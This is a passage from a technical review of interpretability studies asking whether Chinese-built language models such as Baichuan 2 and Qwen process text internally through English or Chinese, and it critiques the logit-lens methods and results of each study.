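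These results are weaker evidence about the latent language than those from the cloze and translation tests, because the two reference answers, an English one about the United States and a Chinese one about China, differ in content as well as language. A model could therefore use English internally without the test detecting it. For example, if the model passed through the English word "Everest" on its way to 珠穆朗玛峰, the test would miss this because it checks only for "McKinley" and 珠穆朗玛峰.

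The Chinese result also has a simpler explanation. In Chinese text, 我国 nearly always means China, and a model trained on enough Chinese will have learned this. It could then give the right answer whatever language its middle layers are closest to.

The models with further training support this explanation. In the cloze task, English predominated in the middle layers of most of them, yet they didn't favour American answers when asked in their specialised language, so English in the middle layers doesn't seem to lead automatically to American answers. However, the sample is small, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the reference answers may have been wrong because they came from the models themselves.

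### One sentence about Qwen1.5

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens on Qwen1.5 and reported no English output in its intermediate layers. Their paper is about training models to translate questions from a few languages without showing them any answers, which they found improved accuracy in many other languages. They used Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4 and 14 billion parameters.

The paper reports the lens result in a single sentence, without a figure or number, and doesn't give the model's size, the task or the language of the prompts. All the plots are of Mistral-7B, which the researchers class as English-centric.

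The Mistral experiment suggests how the researchers probably tested Qwen1.5. Mistral read product reviews in Chinese, Japanese or Russian and had to label each one "positive" or "negative" in the same language. The researchers tracked the probabilities of the labels in that language and in English, and the English label appeared first. If they tested Qwen1.5 in the same way, its lack of English is informative, because the method could detect English in Mistral. Without any data, though, readers can't tell whether English was completely absent or just less probable than in Mistral, or whether this held for all three sizes.

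Even a well-documented absence of English wouldn't show that Qwen1.5 works in Chinese. Suppose the model reads a Russian review and the English word "positive" never appears in its middle layers. Those layers might decode to the Chinese word for "positive", but they might also decode to the Russian word, or to a related English word such as "good", which a search for the exact label would miss. The lens might also return nothing meaningful until the last few layers. Finding Chinese would require measuring the Chinese label during a task in another language, and the researchers don't report doing this.

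The paper's accuracy results also don't show which language Qwen1.5 works in. Teaching Qwen1.5-1.8B to translate questions into Chinese raised its average accuracy on the reviews from 68.35% to between 71.92% and 77.00%, depending on the source languages. Teaching it to translate them into English raised accuracy to between 74.23% and 76.13%. Chinese wasn't clearly the better target, which might suggest that Qwen1.5 doesn't work in Chinese. But Mistral also improved by about the same amount with either target, so the comparison seems to be weak evidence about the latent language.

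The sentence on Qwen1.5 is therefore weak evidence that one early version of Qwen does not pivot through English. It agrees with the Baichuan 2 cloze result but adds little to it.

### Newer Chinese models

There appears to be no published cloze or translation test of this kind for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or ChatGLM. The most recent one-word tests, by Bayazit and colleagues, didn't include a Chinese-built model. Research on newer Qwen models has moved to other tasks. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) uses the logit lens on Qwen3 while it works through long problems, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studies how Qwen3.5 translates whole sentences.

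The closest substitute is a multiple-choice test. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on questions in many languages. They adjusted the multi-token score for length so that long answers weren't at a disadvantage. At every fourth layer, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the question's language and in English.

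The smallest model began close to the language of the question, moved towards English in the middle layers and returned to the language of the question at the end. The two larger models gave more probability to the language of the question in their intermediate layers. So the finding for Qwen1.5 doesn't apply to every later Qwen model, and results from one size may not apply to another. In most cases, the English choices gave more accurate and stable predictions than those in the language of the question.

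Lim and colleagues couldn't have detected Chinese as an intermediate step because they compared only two languages at a time. If Qwen2.5 went through Chinese to answer a Swahili question, the test would show only whether Swahili or English was more probable, even if both were very improbable. Lim and colleagues also describe the training data inconsistently. They cite Qwen in the introduction as an example of training mainly in Chinese, but write in the description of their experiments that Qwen2.5 learned primarily from English.

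Two larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI), show a hint of Chinese. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked them short questions in English, such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, and decoded the hidden states between question and answer. In one sample list of decoded tokens, the Chinese word for boron came first and the English "Neptune", apparently for neptunium, came second. The task contained no Chinese, so this would support a Chinese latent language if it were common. But it is a single example, and the researchers counted English and Chinese matches together, so their results don't show how often each language appeared.

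## Baichuan 2 on running text and on images: Chinese in one study, mostly English in another

Tests with one-word answers follow a single known word through the layers, so they can't show what happens when a model reads prose or looks at a picture. Two studies gave the 7-billion-parameter version of Baichuan 2 these kinds of input, and their results seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues found that its middle layers were closer to Chinese than to English while it processed English Wikipedia sentences. Ananthram and colleagues adapted the model to read images, showed it artworks, and found mostly English, even after training it on Chinese captions.

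### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu and colleagues took the idea of a semantic hub from neuroscience. In the theory they draw on, one region of the brain combines what arrives from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. They propose that language models learn something similar, and their hypothesis has two parts:

- Sharing. Inputs with the same meaning have similar hidden states in the middle layers, whether they are English sentences, Chinese sentences, computer code or images.
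- Anchoring. If one language dominated the training data, these shared hidden states lie closest to the tokens of that language.

An English sentence and its Chinese translation could have very similar hidden states without those states being close to the tokens of either language. Only anchoring, meaning closeness to a language's tokens, bears directly on the latent language.

The researchers tested both parts on four models. They classified Llama-2 and Llama-3 as English-dominant, Baichuan 2 as Chinese-dominant (a disputed label), and BLOOM as having no dominant language.

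### How the language score works

Running text has no list of right answers to look for. Wu and colleagues therefore divided all of the logit lens's probability among languages, in four steps:

1. They ran each model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, over mC4, a large collection of web text sorted by language. This gives p(w|z), the probability of token w in text written in language z.
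2. They used Bayes' rule to get p(z|w), the probability that an occurrence of token w comes from language z. The rule needs a prior, p(z), for how common each language is to begin with, and they gave every language the same one.
3. At each layer and token position, they multiplied p(z|w) by the probability the lens gives to w, and added up the results over the whole vocabulary.
4. They averaged the scores over all token positions.

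In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

p(z|w) ∝ p(w|z) · p(z)

p(z|h) ∝ Σ p(z|w) · P(w|h), summed over all tokens w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still have to be scaled to add up to one across languages.

In this invented example with two languages and three tokens, a model has read the part of an English sentence before "write", and the lens at a middle layer gives the probabilities in the last column.

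| Token | Uses per 10,000 English tokens | Uses per 10,000 Chinese tokens | Probability of English | Probability of Chinese | Lens probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 写 (write) | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

- English: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.35
- Chinese: 0.1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.65

The hidden state counts as 65% Chinese. The score doesn't depend on meaning, so it would be the same if the lens had returned 鱼 (fish) instead of 写 (write), as long as 鱼 also never occurs in English text.

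Wu and colleagues acknowledge that equal priors don't match the real training data. They argue that realistic priors would only strengthen their results, because tokens that several languages share would then count more towards the dominant language. This argument holds for the Llama models, but for Baichuan 2 it assumes that the training data contained more Chinese than English. If English were three times as common as Chinese, the scores in the example would change to 0.42 for English and 0.58 for Chinese. Chinese would still score higher because the prior has no effect on a token that occurs in only one of the languages.

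### Chinese in the middle of English sentences

The researchers calculated the score on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. When the Llama models read Chinese, English led in the intermediate layers and Chinese led only in the final ones. Wendler and colleagues had found the same pattern with one-word tasks, so it also holds for ordinary prose. The pattern was much the same in the 70-billion-parameter Llama models as in the small ones.

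Baichuan 2 showed the reverse. When it read English, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese and its final layers closer to English. BLOOM's intermediate layers were not clearly closer to any one language, and most of the closest tokens there were symbols with no clear meaning.

This result supports the idea that Baichuan 2 works in Chinese more directly than any other result on the model. Both the text and its continuation are in English, so the Chinese can't come from the language of the input or the output. In the one-word tests, by contrast, Chinese appeared only when the task was in Chinese or involved a language that resembles it.

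The result also conflicts with the similarity rule that Zhong and colleagues proposed for balanced bilingual models. Under that rule, Baichuan 2 should use English internally when it reads English and continues in English. One possible reason is model size, since Zhong and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version. Another is that they tracked only the right answer and its translations, whereas the language score counts every token, including Chinese tokens unrelated to the sentence.

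Wu and colleagues did check individual words in Llama-3. They took 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, cut each off before a Chinese word, and compared the lens probability of that word with that of its English translation. They kept only cases where the next token was a complete Chinese word with an entry in a Chinese–English dictionary. In the sentence 今天是开心的一天 (Today is a happy day), only 今天 (today) met both conditions. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English translation was clearly more probable than the Chinese word that came next.

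They report no such check for Baichuan 2, so we don't know whether the Chinese tokens in its middle layers are translations of the English words that come next. If they were, that would be strong evidence that the model passes through Chinese. If they were unrelated to the text, the score would show only that the hidden states lie nearer to the Chinese part of the vocabulary.

The language score could reflect unrelated tokens, because it can be computed even when the lens output is meaningless. If the lens spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary, as it did in the first half of Llama-2's layers, the score depends only on the mix of languages in the vocabulary. Baichuan 2's vocabulary includes many Chinese words and whole phrases, so Chinese would get a sizable score from noise alone.

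Equal priors could make this worse. The researchers also scored languages other than English and Chinese, and a fragment such as "tion" or "an" is common in several Latin-alphabet languages, so its probability is divided among them and only part counts as English. Few Chinese words are written the same way in any other language except Japanese, so more of their probability counts as Chinese.

A simple control would be to calculate the language score for a perfectly even lens output and see how far Baichuan 2's middle layers rise above it. Wu and colleagues plotted a baseline of this kind for the word test on Llama-3 but not for the language score, so the Chinese lead in Baichuan 2 could partly reflect the model's vocabulary. But the Chinese in those layers is unlikely to be all noise, because Zhong and colleagues found Chinese words with the right meaning there in translation tasks.

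### Similar hidden states for translated sentences

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues tested whether English and Chinese share representations in a model, using 5,260 pairs of sentences from professionally translated news. They ran the two sentences of each pair through the model separately and compared the hidden states at the last token by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

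They noticed that models tend to switch back to their dominant language after finishing a sentence, which could distort the comparison. So they added "This represents" to each English sentence and the Chinese equivalent to each Chinese one, which kept the model in the middle of a sentence.

The similarity between translations rose above 0.8 in places. Raw values like this are hard to interpret because hidden states from unrelated sentences can also point in similar directions, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity of sentences that weren't translations of each other. The difference was at most about 0.25 and was highest in the middle layers. All four models showed this pattern.

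Baichuan 2 thus seems to represent an English sentence and its Chinese translation in partly the same way. This fits the idea of shared concepts from the work on Llama-2, but it doesn't show whether those concepts are closer to Chinese or English, because similarity is symmetrical. A model can share meanings across languages without having a latent language that the logit lens can detect. BLOOM also represented translations more similarly than unrelated sentences, yet the lens showed no clear language in its middle layers.

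Wu and colleagues also altered hidden states to see whether the output would change accordingly, but only in models they regard as English-dominant. The evidence for Baichuan 2 is therefore entirely observational.

### Adding images to Llama-2 and Baichuan 2

Ananthram and colleagues suspected that image systems do better on Western than East Asian material partly because of the language model inside them. They built their Llama-2 and Baichuan 2 systems with the published recipe for LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text.

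In such a system, an image encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. The system converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside ordinary tokens, so each patch has its own position in the input and its own hidden state at every layer. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the page for one of the finished models lists CLIP-L as the image encoder and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Baichuan 2 as the language model. The chat version has had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations.

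The researchers trained six systems, pairing each of two language models with three versions of the training material: the English original, a machine translation into Chinese, and an even mix of the two. Each system trained first on 595,375 pairs of images and captions and then on 157,712 machine-written examples of requests and answers about images. A native speaker rated 50 of the Chinese translations at an average of 3.76 out of 4.

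During training, the researchers left the language models' weights unchanged and trained small sets of extra weights alongside them, a technique called LoRA. This helps preserve a model's existing knowledge, but the extra weights can still change its hidden states.

They then decoded the hidden states of the four systems trained on captions in a single language. The pictures came from ArtELingo, a collection of 80,000 artworks. English-speaking and Chinese-speaking annotators had named the emotion each artwork evoked and written a short explanation, called a rationale. For the decoding, the researchers chose artworks where most annotators in one group felt something positive and most in the other felt something negative.

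### Counting decoded words

Ananthram and colleagues applied the logit lens and kept only tokens with a probability above 40%, rather than averaging probabilities over the vocabulary. A hidden state can contribute at most two tokens, since the probabilities of three would total more than 100%, and it contributes none if its probability is spread over many tokens.

Many of the remaining tokens were only parts of words, so the researchers replaced each token with the most frequent word on Wikipedia that contains it. For example, "scap" might become "landscape". They then counted the English and Chinese words at each layer across all the images. Some of these counts are given below.

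| Layer | Llama-2, English captions | Llama-2, Chinese captions | Baichuan 2, English captions | Baichuan 2, Chinese captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 542 English, 0 Chinese | 3,743 English, 0 Chinese | None | None |
| 18 | 11,298 English, 0 Chinese | 11,424 English, 0 Chinese | 382 English, 0 Chinese | 218 English, 1 Chinese |
| 22 | 64,210 English, 7 Chinese | 42,098 English, 0 Chinese | 13,039 English, 80 Chinese | 8,514 English, 1,155 Chinese |
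| 26 | 75,188 English, 0 Chinese | 46,590 English, 0 Chinese | 46,871 English, 1 Chinese | 17,342 English, 10,140 Chinese |
| 30 | 77,346 English, 0 Chinese | 45,040 English, 3 Chinese | 34,484 English, 0 Chinese | 7,454 English, 4,578 Chinese |
| 33 | 74,435 English, 0 Chinese | 51,387 English, 135 Chinese | 70,039 English, 0 Chinese | 22,363 English, 12,905 Chinese |

Both language models have 32 layers, so the published numbering up to 33 presumably includes the input to the first layer.

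Ananthram and colleagues conclude that Llama-2's hidden states decode only to English, while Baichuan 2's decode to both English and Chinese. The counts support the claim about Baichuan 2 only for the system trained on Chinese captions, where about 37% of the decoded words at layer 26 were Chinese. In the system trained on English captions, Chinese words peaked at about 2% (120 of 5,902) at layer 21 and had almost disappeared by layer 26. Chinese words did not outnumber English ones at any layer in either system.

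Llama-2's lack of Chinese words may arise because the model represents images in a way that is close to English, as the researchers believe. Its smaller vocabulary may also contribute, because the lens is less likely to give a single Chinese token more than 40% probability if the vocabulary has no token for the whole word.

The method for turning tokens into words may also favour English. A fragment in Latin letters can come from a French word, a name or a piece of code, but the method would still turn it into an English word if that were its most frequent match on Wikipedia. A Chinese character has far fewer possible sources other than Chinese. The researchers don't report how many of the English words began as short fragments, so it's unclear how much this matters.

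### What the image positions can show

The hidden states in this experiment appear to come from the positions of the image patches, not from the text the system writes. The researchers describe decoding the images and don't mention any text. The last layer also points to image positions, because it would have to favour Chinese at positions that were producing Chinese text. The Llama-2 system trained on Chinese captions writes fluent Chinese, but its last layer decodes to 51,387 English words and only 135 Chinese ones.

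The logit lens has a different meaning at image positions, where there is no right next token to predict. As Wu and colleagues point out, image models of this kind never learn to produce output there. The lens can only show which tokens a patch's hidden state is close to.

That can still be meaningful. Wu and colleagues showed the original LLaVA images of a single colour, and in some middle layers the English name of the colour was the closest token more than 20% of the time. But a patch that decodes to "red" shows how the system labels part of a picture, not which language the model would use to work out an answer.

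How these systems are trained could also determine the language of the labels. Training on English captions rewards a system for converting image patches into vectors from which it can easily write English words. These vectors might therefore end up close to English tokens even if the language model passes through Chinese when given only text. CLIP, the image encoder, had learned largely from English captions, which might help explain why English labels still outnumbered Chinese ones after training on Chinese captions.

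### Similarity to Chinese viewers' explanations

Ananthram and colleagues also asked whether the decoded words reflected how Chinese-speaking viewers saw the artworks. They used XLM-R, a multilingual model that can compare the meanings of words and sentences, to measure how similar each decoded word was to the English and Chinese rationales for the same artwork. They then divided the average similarity to the English rationales by the average similarity to the Chinese ones, so a ratio above 1 means the decoded words were closer to the English rationales.

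At layer 26, the ratios were:

- 1.36 for Llama-2 with English captions
- 1.32 for Llama-2 with Chinese captions
- 1.21 for Baichuan 2 with English captions
- 1.23 for Baichuan 2 with Chinese captions

The paper says that Baichuan 2's decoded words are more similar to the Chinese rationales than Llama-2's are, and that Baichuan 2 "actually leverages associations that are culturally Chinese". The comparison with Llama-2 is correct for the later layers. But overall, all four systems were closer to the English rationales than to the Chinese ones. A Baichuan 2 system was closer to the Chinese rationales at only two layers, where the researchers had decoded seven words and three words respectively.

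The language of the words doesn't seem to explain Baichuan 2's lower ratios, although XLM-R may rate two texts as more similar when they are in the same language. The Baichuan 2 system trained on English captions had only one Chinese word at layer 26, yet its ratio was as low as that of the system with 10,140. Its English words must therefore differ from Llama-2's in some way that brings them closer to what Chinese viewers wrote. They might express more Chinese associations, as the researchers suggest, or they might just be vaguer words that fit either set of rationales. The paper gives no examples that would settle this and no margins of error for the ratios.

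### Cultural bias in the answers

To measure cultural bias, the researchers asked the systems which emotion each artwork evokes, then scored the answers against the English-speaking annotators' choices and against the Chinese-speaking annotators'. Bias is the first score divided by the second, so a bias of 2 means that a system matched the English speakers' choices twice as often as the Chinese speakers'. These results are for artworks on which the two groups felt opposite emotions. Each system answered in the language of the captions it had learned from, either English or Chinese.

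| Language model | Language of the question | Match with English speakers | Match with Chinese speakers | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | 24.9% | 7.2% | 3.45 |
| Baichuan 2 | English | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.71 |
| Llama-2 | Chinese | 20.7% | 8.4% | 2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | Chinese | 30.6% | 24.9% | 1.23 |

With eight emotions to choose from, random guessing would match either group about 12.5% of the time. Only Baichuan 2 with Chinese questions matched the Chinese speakers more often than that, and even then the bias was still above 1.

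The improvement from Llama-2 to Baichuan 2 is significant for Chinese questions, with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and the researchers treated values below 0.05 as significant.) For English questions on these artworks, the drop from 3.45 to 2.71 has a p-value of 0.081, so it isn't significant by that standard, although the paper describes it as significant. On the full set of artworks, the drop for English questions was smaller, from 2.20 to 1.98, but significant.

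When asked in Chinese, Baichuan 2 also showed less bias than Llama-2 on multiple-choice questions about photographs from English-speaking countries and China (1.17 against 1.50), but the systems did not differ significantly in bias when naming everyday objects.

The researchers present the decoded words as an explanation for the lower bias. The system with many Chinese words among them did have the lowest bias. But the Baichuan 2 system trained on English captions also had a somewhat lower bias than Llama-2 on the full set, though hardly any of its decoded words were Chinese. A model's cultural assumptions don't seem to depend on whether Chinese tokens can be decoded from its hidden states, which fits the earlier results on questions about "our country".

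The bilingual systems weaken the link further. The Baichuan 2 system trained on captions in both languages had the highest bias in the experiment, 5.50, when asked in English and the lowest, 1.19, when asked in Chinese. In the example prompt on Hugging Face, the image comes before the question, and a hidden state can't use information from later positions. If the researchers used this order throughout, the hidden states at the image positions would have been identical for both questions, and the difference in bias must have arisen later, when the system read the question or wrote its answer. The published counts don't cover those later positions or the bilingual systems.

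Chinese questions also don't reliably reduce bias in image models from Chinese companies. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen-VL without retraining it. When they switched from English to Chinese, its bias fell from 1.23 to 1.07 on the same photograph questions but rose from 1.05 to 1.29 on the full set of artworks. The rise on artworks means little, because with Chinese questions the model scored only about 5% against either group.

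### Possible reasons for the conflict

The two studies used the same model family but differed in almost everything else.

| | Wu and colleagues | Ananthram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Baichuan 2 | 7 billion parameters, base or chat not stated | 7 billion parameters, chat |
| Further training | None by the researchers | Images with English or translated Chinese captions |
| Input | Wikipedia sentences | Artworks |
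| Positions decoded | Text tokens | Apparently image patches |
| Measure | Share of all lens probability, averaged over positions | Number of words from tokens above 40% |

The captions are the only one of these differences whose effect anyone has measured. Of two Baichuan 2 systems that differed only in the language of their captions, the one trained on Chinese captions had 10,140 Chinese words at layer 26 and the other had 1. Training on captions has a large effect on which language appears at the image positions, so the English in these systems is weak evidence about Baichuan 2 before that training. But the captions can't be the whole explanation, because English stayed ahead even in the system that saw only Chinese captions.

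The measures could also produce opposite results from the same hidden state. In an invented example, the lens gives "sad" a probability of 45%, 悲伤 (sad) 30% and 悲 (sorrow) 25%, and each token occurs in only one language.

- Language score: 45% English, 55% Chinese.
- Count of tokens above 40%: one English word, no Chinese words.

Wu and colleagues would classify the hidden state as mostly Chinese, while Ananthram and colleagues would classify it as entirely English. This might happen often in Baichuan 2 if its large Chinese vocabulary has several tokens for the same idea. The reverse could also happen, since English words have variants too, such as "sad", "Sad" and "sadness". How often either happens is unknown.

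The two measures may also reflect different layers. Wu and colleagues describe the dominant language as most prominent in the early and middle layers. In the Baichuan 2 image systems, almost no tokens passed the 40% threshold before layer 16, and the counts became large only after layer 20. Baichuan 2 could therefore lean weakly towards Chinese in earlier layers, where the threshold excludes nearly everything, and more clearly towards English in later ones. The system trained on English captions shows traces of Chinese around layer 21, which would fit this explanation but are very small. Noise in the earlier layers could also explain the difference between the studies, because the language score would count it and the threshold would remove it.

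Text and image positions may differ for the reasons already given, but no published experiment has compared them in the same Baichuan 2 system. Giving one of the image systems English sentences without a picture and calculating the language score would be enough. If Chinese still led in the middle layers, the English in the original experiment would come from the images.

The effect of chat training is the hardest to judge, because nobody seems to have compared the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Baichuan 2 on the same text. Chat training could make English or Chinese more prominent, depending on the language of the example conversations. If Wu and colleagues used the base version, chat training might account for some of the difference between the two studies.

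Researchers could separate these explanations without training a new model by giving the base and chat versions the same English sentences, applying both measures to the same hidden states, and checking whether the Chinese tokens translate the next English word. If the language score favoured Chinese and the word count favoured English, much of the conflict would come from the measures. If both favoured Chinese in the base and chat versions, the English in the image study would more likely come from the images or the captions. If the Chinese tokens were unrelated to the sentences, the reversal would no longer be evidence that Baichuan 2 passes through Chinese when it reads English.

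## Qwen models on long reasoning problems

Much of the recent work on the middle layers of Qwen models uses reasoning problems, such as competition mathematics and logic puzzles. It mostly finds English in those layers, unlike the brief report on Qwen1.5 by Zhang and colleagues. Chinese tokens do appear in Qwen3's layers while the model processes an English question, but nobody appears to have counted them. Most of the studies compare other languages only with English, so they could have missed Chinese.

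### Visible reasoning and latent language

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and often doesn't restrict the language of the trace. They can also train a smaller model on traces from a larger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several Qwen2.5 models, which many of the studies below use.

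The language of a trace is part of the output, whereas researchers infer a latent language from hidden states. The two can differ, as when Llama-2 wrote Chinese while its middle layers decoded to English. The language of a trace, including any switch into Chinese, therefore doesn't show whether the middle layers are close to Chinese. The trace can still affect the hidden states, because the model takes the tokens it has already written as input. If it has just written a Chinese sentence, Chinese in the next hidden states may simply come from that sentence.

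Qwen reasoning models visibly switch between Chinese and English almost only on Chinese problems. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave ten models 500 mathematics problems in both languages. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, switched languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems and 0.6% of the English ones. The later QwQ-32B switched on 29.2% and 0.5%, respectively. The switches were usually short, and only 4.28% of the tokens QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for Chinese problems were in English.

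Li and colleagues conclude that English is the model's preferred language for reasoning. Some switches to English have simpler explanations, though. "Undefined" is one token in English, while its Chinese equivalents take two, and phrases such as "Final Answer" may come from training examples. Preventing the model from writing English on the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on questions from China's college entrance exam.

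Models sometimes use Chinese in their visible reasoning about questions that contain no Chinese. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tested models in six languages on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models' reasoning about English and Chinese puzzles mostly stayed in the language of the puzzle. For puzzles in the other four languages, the models often mixed in English, Chinese or both.

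The researchers also restricted the traces to one script by blocking tokens from other scripts. The table gives the share of puzzles solved by two R1-distilled models, one built on Qwen2.5 and the other on Llama 3.3.

| Language of the puzzle | Qwen 32B, unrestricted | Qwen 32B, Latin letters | Qwen 32B, Chinese characters | Llama 70B, unrestricted | Llama 70B, Latin letters | Llama 70B, Chinese characters |
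|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 49% | 45% | 34% | 55% | 34% |
| Hindi | 39% | 60% | 28% | 33% | 71% | 49% |
| Japanese | 41% | 56% | 25% | 31% | 64% | 49% |
| English | 86% | 85% | 46% | 81% | 79% | 62% |
| Chinese | 70% | 61% | 67% | 67% | 55% | 69% |

The Qwen-based model did better in Latin letters than in Chinese characters on everything except Chinese puzzles. A smaller Qwen-based model with 14 billion parameters did better in Chinese characters on both Chinese and Arabic puzzles (43% against 32% on Arabic). The latent language doesn't seem to explain these results. If it did, Chinese characters should suit the Qwen-based model better than the Llama-based one, but the Llama-based model solved more puzzles in Chinese characters in every language except Arabic.

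### Chinese tokens in Qwen3's layers

The most direct sign of Chinese inside a newer Qwen model comes from a study of Japanese. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai of the Japanese company CyberAgent compared three models with 8 billion parameters and a common origin:

- Qwen3-8B.
- Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese text and then on reasoning in English.
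- CAT-Thinking, which Jinnai made from Swallow, partly by rewarding it for writing its traces in Japanese.

Jinnai used 50 prompts each from the English and Japanese versions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 50 from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and 30 from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. He applied the logit lens at the first token of the trace and checked whether the five most probable tokens at each layer were English.

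On the English GPQA questions, Qwen3 turned to English at an earlier layer than the other two models. Swallow and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. When Jinnai inspected the tokens by hand, CAT-Thinking's seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while Qwen3's and Swallow's included many Chinese tokens.

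The published example of Chinese tokens in Qwen3 comes from an English question. Qwen3 wrote no Japanese on the English problem sets, and its sample trace is in English, so the language of the prompt or output probably didn't cause the Chinese tokens. Earlier Chinese in the trace can't have caused them either, because the model hadn't written any yet. In these respects, the example resembles Wu and colleagues' finding that Baichuan 2's middle layers were closer to Chinese while it read English.

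However, the first token of a trace carries little of the reasoning. Qwen3's sample trace opens with "Okay, let's try to figure out", so the lens was probably showing how the model arrives at a word like "Okay". The Chinese tokens might be equivalents of "Okay", which would suggest that the model goes through Chinese to reach the English word, or they might be unrelated to it. Jinnai doesn't discuss their meaning.

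The first token of a trace can also be a poor guide to the language of the rest. On the Japanese GPQA questions, 73% of Swallow's traces contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese syllabic script. Yet at the last layer, the score for non-English tokens was no higher than 0.16 on any of the four problem sets. A score near 1 means the tokens are almost entirely non-English.

Jinnai distinguished only English from non-English because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, which also complicated the one-word tests. Some tokens can still be told apart, since hiragana appears only in Japanese and simplified characters such as 则 appear in Chinese but not in standard Japanese. Researchers could set a lower limit by counting the tokens that are certainly Chinese, and an upper limit by adding those that might be. Jinnai recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty.

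Researchers could use such a count to test whether Qwen3 moves from Chinese in earlier layers to English in later ones, as Baichuan 2 may do. But some Chinese tokens would appear by chance, as with Baichuan 2.

Qwen3 strongly favors English in its visible reasoning. Jinnai also tried to train Qwen3-8B to reason in Japanese without the extra Japanese text used to train Swallow. After 15,000 training steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, the same number as after 4,000 steps. The model built on Swallow wrote all its traces in Japanese within a few hundred steps.

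Another trace of Chinese appears in a vector linked to noticing mistakes, described in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Adding more of this vector to a model's hidden states made the model detect more errors. Applying the unembedding matrix to the vector gives English words such as "Wait" and "Nope" alongside Chinese ones such as 却 (but) and 但实际上 (but actually). This mix of English and Chinese appeared in both Qwen3-4B and a 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model.

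A vector close to both "Wait" and 却 fits the idea that a model shares concepts between languages, but it isn't evidence for Chinese over English as the latent language. The two vectors come from late layers (29 of 36 in the smaller model and 57 of 64 in the larger), so they provide little evidence about the middle layers.

### How much English, and in which models

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found English in most layers of two Qwen3 models. They gave the models exam questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. At each layer, they took the most probable token at every position of the model's response, joined the tokens into words and ran a program that estimates the language of each word. In Qwen3-8B, English was the most probable language in most layers. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the language of the question became more probable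 only after layer 55.

The method can detect other languages, since in BLOOM it gave English a probability below 10%. But the English in Qwen3-32B may partly reflect the language the model was writing in. When the whole prompt was in one language, only 45% of its responses to the exam questions were in that language, and when the instructions were in English, only 8% were. A model about to write an English word should have English in its last layers, and perhaps in earlier ones, whatever its latent language.

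Tamo and colleagues didn't test Chinese prompts, and they discuss only English and the language of the question. So their results don't show how much Chinese appeared in the layers, or whether Qwen3 would also pass through English when asked a question in Chinese.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a clean test for Chinese. They applied the logit lens to R1-distilled models working on Arabic and Hindi puzzles, and recorded the script of the most probable token at each layer. On Hindi puzzles, the Llama-based model's layers decoded mainly to Latin letters, and Hindi script appeared only near the end. Neither Arabic nor Hindi shares a script with Chinese, so Chinese characters would have been easy to recognise in the middle layers of the Qwen-based models, but the paper doesn't report how common they were.

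For the Qwen-based models, Wang and colleagues report only correlations between the scripts in the layers and those in the traces as the puzzles became harder. In the 32-billion-parameter model on Hindi puzzles, the correlation was 0.92 for Latin letters and 0.94 for Hindi script. They conclude that language mixing reflects the models' internal preferences. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will be strongly correlated. If the layer averages include the last layers, which produce the trace, some of the agreement is also automatic.

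Model size may matter too. In the multiple-choice tests described earlier, which don't require a written trace, only the smallest Qwen2.5 model was closer to English in its middle layers. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) found a similar split by size in Google's Gemma 2.

| Model | Closer language in the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | English |
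| Gemma 2, 9 billion | English |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | The question's language, from about layer 22 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | English |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | The question's language, from about layer 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | The question's language, from about layer 40 |

Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 behaved like the large models and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 like the small ones. One possible reason is that the Qwen models learned from a different mix of languages. The pattern within Qwen2.5 isn't simple either, since the question's language became dominant much later in the largest model than in the mid-sized one.

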